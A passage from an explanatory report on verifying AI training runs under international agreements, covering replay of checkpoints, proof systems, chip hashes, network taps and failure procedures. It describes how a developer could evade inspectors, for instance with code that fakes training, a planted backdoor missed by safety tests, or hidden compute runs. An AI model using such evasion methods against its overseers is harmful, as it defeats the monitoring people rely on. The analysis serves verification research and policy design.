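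Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The riskiest of the thirteen open problems they list is proving the backward pass of a language model in a chip's own floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this, and failure would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a model with a million parameters. Kaizen has already handled a larger model, but it was an image classifier trained with whole-number arithmetic. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Frontier developers use all three, so the word "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast, and the 36-month estimate seems optimistic.

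### Errors in the equations

A proof can be valid and still support a false result if its designers left out a condition. Suppose a proof has to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2. The proof system checks that $17 = 5 \times 3 + 2$, but its designers forgot to require a remainder smaller than 5. A forger could claim that the answer is 1 with remainder 12, and the proof would pass.

Xia and colleagues found a similar gap in a revised public version of zkLLM. The code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proved, so a proof still passed after they changed only the weights. They tested inference, but a training proof with this flaw would be worthless, because its purpose is to connect two sets of weights.

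Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use one public checking program for every model, so that outside experts could examine and attack it. A mistake in translating the developer's training code could make an honest proof fail but would not let a false one pass. This design guards well against careless mistakes by individual developers, but an undiscovered flaw in the shared program would affect every proof. A developer that found the flaw first could forge records, and its proofs would still pass the inspector's checks. This is another reason for long storage, which would let the inspector demand new proofs after the flaw was fixed.

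### Rounding and hardware faults

Copying every rounding decision solves the mismatch between proofs and real training, but it rules out the fast random check for matrix products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest two ways to restore that check. Developers could train with 8-bit whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition, though no frontier developer currently does so for a whole run. Alternatively, proof systems could accept small errors. Recent theoretical work on this approach includes a sumcheck protocol for approximate calculations and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think accepting small errors could cut the computation needed for proofs by a factor of 10 to 100, but the two sides would again have to agree on a tolerance.

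Faulty hardware is also a problem for exact proofs. Chips flip a bit without reporting an error about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such faults. An honest developer could not prove a step that contained one, so a dishonest developer could blame a fault for a false step.

### Architecture and methods

Most existing zero-knowledge proof systems reveal the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret. Baker and colleagues cited this as a drawback, along with an overhead they estimated at about 500,000 times. In the 2026 design, the inspector receives only a hash of the architecture, but the public record still reveals the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

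This kind of proof would protect the short secrets that are hardest to keep inside a sealed room, such as the idea behind a new training method. But the proof program accepts only operations from a public list. A developer that invented a new kind of layer would have to build it from listed operations or ask for it to be added, and rivals would learn from the request what to look for.

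## What a match proves and what to do when there is none

A successful replay supports only the claim that the declared code and data lead from one saved checkpoint to the next. For most agreements, inspectors would also need to establish that the declared run obeyed the rule and that the developer did not break the rule in some other run. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to cheat will do so wherever inspectors check least well. Replaying hundreds of segments therefore achieves little if inspectors don't know how many chips the developer owns.

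| Conclusion | What replay contributes | What the inspector also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The declared segment is repeatable | Direct evidence for each replayed segment | Confirmation that the code really trains a model |
| The declared run obeyed the rule | Confidence that the record is genuine | Tests of the computation, the data or the final model |
| The developer trained nothing else that broke the rule | An account of part of the chips' time | A list of the developer's chips and evidence of what they did |

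### Code that only looks like training

A segment can replay perfectly even if some of its code does no training. Baker and colleagues describe a program that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the "training data". The trusted cluster runs the same program on the same data and gets the same weights. In the running example, the text of one segment holds about a hundredth as much information as the weights, so it could carry a small change that plants a backdoor but not a whole new model.

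To prevent this, they suggest that the developer divide its code into three parts. The first calculates the loss, the second calculates the gradient, and the third updates the weights using only the current and earlier gradients. The cluster runs each part separately and passes only the permitted values between them. It can also replace the developer's gradient program with a standard one and check whether the results agree. A forger would then have to hide the copying in the loss calculation, where the inspector can look most closely. The developer may have to supply both a divided version of its code for inspection and the fast version it used, and show that they give similar results.

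### Testing the record against the rule

Once the inspector trusts the record, the trusted cluster can run further programs on it and release only their verdicts. If the rule limits computation, a program can count the operations in a replayed step and multiply by the number of steps, which gives $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in the running example. Counting during the replay is safer than relying on the developer's description of the model, because the code may perform more operations than the description suggests.

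If the rule bans certain training data, the program can examine a random sample. The run uses about 4.9 billion examples. If a million of them are forbidden, a sample of 14,700 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The program then has to recognise the forbidden example. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether words or symbols occur with unusual frequency, measuring how well an existing model predicts the text, and having a capable AI model read it. The developer could also show where each sampled example came from, for instance by giving its position in a public dataset. These methods should find ordinary documents on a banned subject, but they are less reliable if the developer has disguised the material, for example by encoding biological sequences as something else.

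Checking compliance with a rule about what a model can do requires testing the final weights. Shavit would include tests in which the inspector trains the model a little further on a task, since simple questions may not reveal everything the model can do. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of such evaluations is at an early stage. A good score on an agreed safety test shows only that the model passed that test, and a backdoor triggered by a secret input would probably not affect the score.

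### Hashes saved on the chips

A developer could pass all these tests with its declared runs and still train a forbidden model without declaring it. The inspector needs evidence from the machines to find such a run.

Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips should collect this evidence. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, usually millions or billions of numbers. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause training, copy the slice to the developer's storage and hash it. The hash would stay in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can change, or go to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing is random because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

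Inspectors later choose chips at random. They visit the data centre, or the developer sends the servers to a neutral site after removing the storage. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for physical tampering. For every hash, the developer must supply a transcript of the run that produced it. The trusted cluster replays a segment of that run and compares the relevant slice of the weights with the one the chip recorded. If the developer has no transcript for a hash, it has probably hidden a run.

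A large run occupies many chips, and a single unexplained hash is enough to expose it, so inspectors can leave most chips alone. Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each round as

$$s \geq \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-bw)}, \qquad b = \frac{H}{aCT}, \qquad w = 1-e^{-fT_m}$$

where $p$ is the desired chance of detection, $H$ the limit on operations, $a$ the number of operations a chip can do in a day, $T$ the length of the run in days, $C$ the number of chips the developer owns, $f$ the average number of hashes a chip saves per day, and $T_m$ the number of days between inspection rounds. The value $b$ is the share of the developer's chips that the run must occupy, and $w$ is the chance that one of those chips has saved at least one hash since the last round. The factor $T_m/T$ divides the inspections among the rounds that take place during the run.

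One row of Shavit's table covers a limit of about $10^{25}$ operations and a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A year-long run of that size would occupy 314 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31 per cent chance of being involved. If chips save a hash every ten days on average, an involved chip has a 95 per cent chance of holding one after a month. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the run. Inspectors need to make 771 inspections a year, or 63 a month, for a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

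The developer gains little by changing the number of chips. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, while using more chips for a shorter time raises it. But the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. A hash from the first $10^{25}$ operations does not prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped there. Inspectors who want to catch smaller excesses must use a lower limit in the formula, which requires more inspections.

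Larger runs are easier to find, so 60 inspections a year are enough to enforce a limit of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is close to the size of the running example. Larger stocks of chips make the work harder. Several developers could also share one hidden run, each contributing only a few chips, so Shavit considers treating the whole world as one developer. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to enforce the limit of $10^{25}$ operations. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

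The chip requirements of this proposal are harder to meet than the arithmetic. The chips must run only approved firmware, block a return to older versions and prove which version they are using. They must also sign and encrypt messages, and the firmware must be able to interrupt other work and read the chip's memory. Shavit noted in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that it might be impossible to add them. The firmware also has to find where the weights are stored in memory, which varies between training programs. It cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computations that run on the same chips, such as climate models. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves this problem, so his guarantee covers only the chips that the developer allows inspectors to monitor.

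### Network traffic as evidence

In 2026, Cankaya proposed a system that collects evidence from network cables and needs no special features in the AI chips. Inspectors attach a network tap to every cable into or out of a group of computers. The tap hashes all the data that passes through, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer stores the traffic itself or keeps what it needs to regenerate it exactly. The developer also records which hashes belong to which piece of work.

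The inspector later picks hashes at random. The developer loads the corresponding traffic into the sealed room, where machines repeat the declared work and check whether it would have produced that traffic. Outgoing traffic that no declared work explains would be a sign of hidden activity. Cankaya does not know how much of the traffic developers can explain, because much of a data centre's traffic has nothing to do with running or training a model.

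Training is harder to monitor with taps than the use of a finished model. A few hundred chips can run a finished model for customers without the rest of the data centre, so their heavy internal traffic stays inside the group. The taps then record mostly customers' questions and the model's answers, which are small and easy to interpret. A trillion tokens of text take up only about 4 terabytes.

Thousands of chips have to combine their gradients at every training step. A full set of gradients for the trillion-parameter model, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 2 terabytes, which adds up to 200 petabytes over 100,000 steps. That is nearly 17 times the size of the checkpoint archive, and some layouts send the gradients across the network several times. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap between servers could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds. The gradients mean little on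 their own. The links that carry them are also sensitive to delay, so the equipment Cankaya would use to remove hidden messages from the traffic would slow the run.

The inspector can put the taps around the entire training cluster instead. The taps then capture the code and data going in and the checkpoints coming out, and the inspector has to use replay to establish that the inputs lead to the outputs. A hidden run would normally have to bring in its own data and take out its own weights across the same boundary. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise those weights as harmless output or generate the data inside the cluster. Alternatively, taps on the internal links could record random samples of the traffic. Cankaya lists it as an open question whether simple optical splitters can do this at the speeds of modern networks.

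Taps suit a near-term agreement better than hashes on chips because inspectors can add them to existing data centres. However, nobody has yet built a complete tap or shown that it can withstand a state's attempts to defeat it.

### Chip time left unexplained

Both kinds of evidence help show that the declared work ran on the developer's machines. The inspector also has to know whether that work took up all of the machines' time, because a developer can cheat by making its chips look slower than they are. The example cluster has about 39,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, and completes the declared run in 90 days. If the chips can do 500 trillion, the run takes 72 days. That leaves 18 days, enough for a hidden run of about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or three times the limit in Shavit's example.

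Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may run at less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software. An inspector should therefore assume that the developer's software is about as efficient as the best known for that kind of work. The developer could still inflate its account by declaring the same work twice or by adding useless calculations to its code. Baker and colleagues think the useless calculations would be harder to detect. Power meters can provide a further check, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns over time.

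Inspectors can narrow the search for hidden training by making some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group but a very slow connection to the outside. Such a group can run a model that answers questions in text, but it cannot efficiently exchange gradients with other groups. Inspectors could leave it out of the search as long as they guard the cables.

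None of this helps with machines that the inspector does not know about. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out one large run together. They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than looking for secret data centres. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make suitable chips. That makes future production fairly easy to monitor, but monitoring the plants would not locate chips that companies have already sold.

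### Runs that start from other models

Many declared runs will not start from random weights. A developer may continue training an earlier model, merge several models, or train a new one on text generated by another model. In each case, replaying the declared run reveals nothing about the earlier models.

Baker and colleagues propose that any model in large-scale use should have a declared training history. The same reasoning applies to any model a developer uses as a starting point. Suppose the limit is $10^{26}$ operations, and a developer declares a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ that starts from a model whose training had already used $9 \times 10^{25}$. The total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, which exceeds the limit even though the declared run is well below it. The inspector therefore has to add up the operations for the whole chain of models and be able to replay segments of each model's training.

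An inspector can check how earlier models were trained if the developer trained them itself and kept the records. If someone else published the model, the inspector can compare hashes to confirm that the developer started from the published file, but usually has no training transcript to replay. A state could therefore secretly train a forbidden model, publish it under another name and then declare it as an innocent starting point. Baker and colleagues consider a similar trick with public datasets. They suggest accepting only datasets old enough to make the trick impractically slow, and concede that this would somewhat reduce the performance of the developer's model. An agreement could apply the same rule to published models.

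To merge two models, a developer may simply average their weights:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}W_A + \tfrac{1}{2}W_B$$

The trusted cluster can repeat this calculation quickly, but a match does not show how the developer obtained $W_A$ or $W_B$. Both need records of how they were produced, and the operations used to produce them should count towards the limit.

When a model learns from another model's text, the record contains only the text, and the replay treats it like any other training data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer supply the program that generated the text, but note that this program could itself be malicious. If the developer owns the other model, the trusted cluster can regenerate a sample of the text, as it would for reinforcement learning. If the text came from another company's online service, the inspector may have only a log of the answers. The agreement also has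 to state whether the operations used to train the other model count towards the limit. If they do not, a developer could secretly train a large forbidden model, use it to write training text and declare only the smaller model that learned from it.

### How often an honest developer would fail

Replays will sometimes fail for innocent reasons. If an honest segment fails once in 1,000 replays, 300 replays will produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.999^{300}$). A single failure is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a developer has falsified 1 per cent of its segments. The 300 replays would raise an alarm for about 96 per cent of developers that had cheated this way and 26 per cent of honest ones. An alarm would raise the probability that this developer has cheated from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

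Several failures are much stronger evidence of falsification than one. With 300 replays, an honest developer has about a 0.4 per cent chance of failing three or more times, whereas a developer that had falsified 1 per cent of its segments would fail about three times on average.

The failure rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the real rate at frontier scale could be far higher. The example run takes about 84 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues cite two older studies that found roughly one to thirty memory errors per billion hours, which would mean at most two or three in the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count errors that chips do not report, and give a rate of one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, an average segment would contain one to eight errors. If each error changed the weights, more than half of all honest segments would fail an exact comparison.

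Repeating the segment would not clear the developer in such a case, because the error happened once, during the original run, and would not recur even on the developer's own machines. An agreement that requires exact matching may therefore need an exception for small differences, with a limit on how many segments can use it. That would bring back some of the risk of a tolerance. Before any agreement, developers could measure how often these errors occur by repeating randomly chosen steps of an ordinary large run.

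### What to do after a failure

The table below lists the three ways a check can fail, using Cankaya's classification. Cankaya does not specify what an investigation should involve. Baker and colleagues recommend repeating computations that show large discrepancies. The other technical steps in the table follow from how replay works and do not come from either source.

| Result | Status | Technical steps |
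|---|---|---|
| Missing file | Outright failure, according to Cankaya | Set a deadline for a backup copy; recompute the file from the previous checkpoint and check its hash; if that fails, replay across the gap to the next available checkpoint |
| File does not fit its hash | Outright failure, according to Cankaya | Copy the file again and hash it on another machine; check the secret random value; try the backup; then proceed as for a missing file |
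| Replay ends at different weights | Reason to investigate, according to Cankaya | Repeat the segment; check the inputs and software versions; repeat it on other hardware; find the first step that differs; replay neighbouring segments |

An inspector can safely allow a developer many attempts to supply the right file, because no false file will match the hash. The deadline matters more than the number of attempts. A missing file can be recomputed only if the calculation repeats exactly. If a checkpoint is lost for good, the cluster has to replay two segments in one go, which takes 18 days in the running example. If the result matches at the end, the missing file probably concealed nothing important, but the developer has still broken the record-keeping rule.

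Repeated replays need a stricter limit because, if honest results vary slightly, a false segment just outside the tolerance might pass on the fifth or tenth attempt. The two sides should agree beforehand how many times to repeat the replay and how to combine the results, for example by requiring most of them to match.

Replaying a failed segment on other hardware helps locate the cause. If the segment fails on one cluster but matches on another with the developer's chip type, the first cluster probably caused the failure. If it fails everywhere, the inspector can replay the segments on either side. If these also fail, the developer may have recorded its software or chip layout wrongly for a whole stretch of the run. If they match, the problem is confined to one segment. A hardware error could explain this, but so could a join between two runs, so matching neighbours do not clear the developer.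 The inspector should then look for an unusually large change in the weights and test whether the model learned the declared data.

If the technical steps leave the failure unexplained, the inspector has to ask for more information. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses:

1. The inspector asks the developer for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
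2. Inspectors check the suspicious part of the run or data centre more intensively, for example by replaying a larger share of its segments.
3. The developer allows the tests to release more than a pass or fail. More people may examine the records, starting with the developer's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the inspector reading the code.
4. In extreme cases, the developer turns off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
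5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that a developer cannot build up a large violation from many doubtful cases.

The third response gives an inspector a reason to cause failures. A rival state that wanted to see the developer's code could tamper with its own cluster in the sealed room so that honest segments failed. The agreement could prevent this by allowing fuller disclosure only after the third party's cluster has also failed to reproduce the segment. Even then, the inspector should see only the records for that segment at first.

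The parties also have to decide whom to blame. A company may have cheated without its government's knowledge, or a customer may have misused rented chips. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations they could reasonably have discovered. If one of them fails to report a violation that inspectors later find, that suggests it was involved.

Cankaya adds that the procedure must always end in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. The check won't deter developers who can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. He cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence. He therefore wants the two sides to test the system before they rely on it, so that they learn which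 false alarms are typical. They could test it on old training runs that both accept as honest, then falsify a few segments and see whether the procedure distinguishes them from the honest ones.
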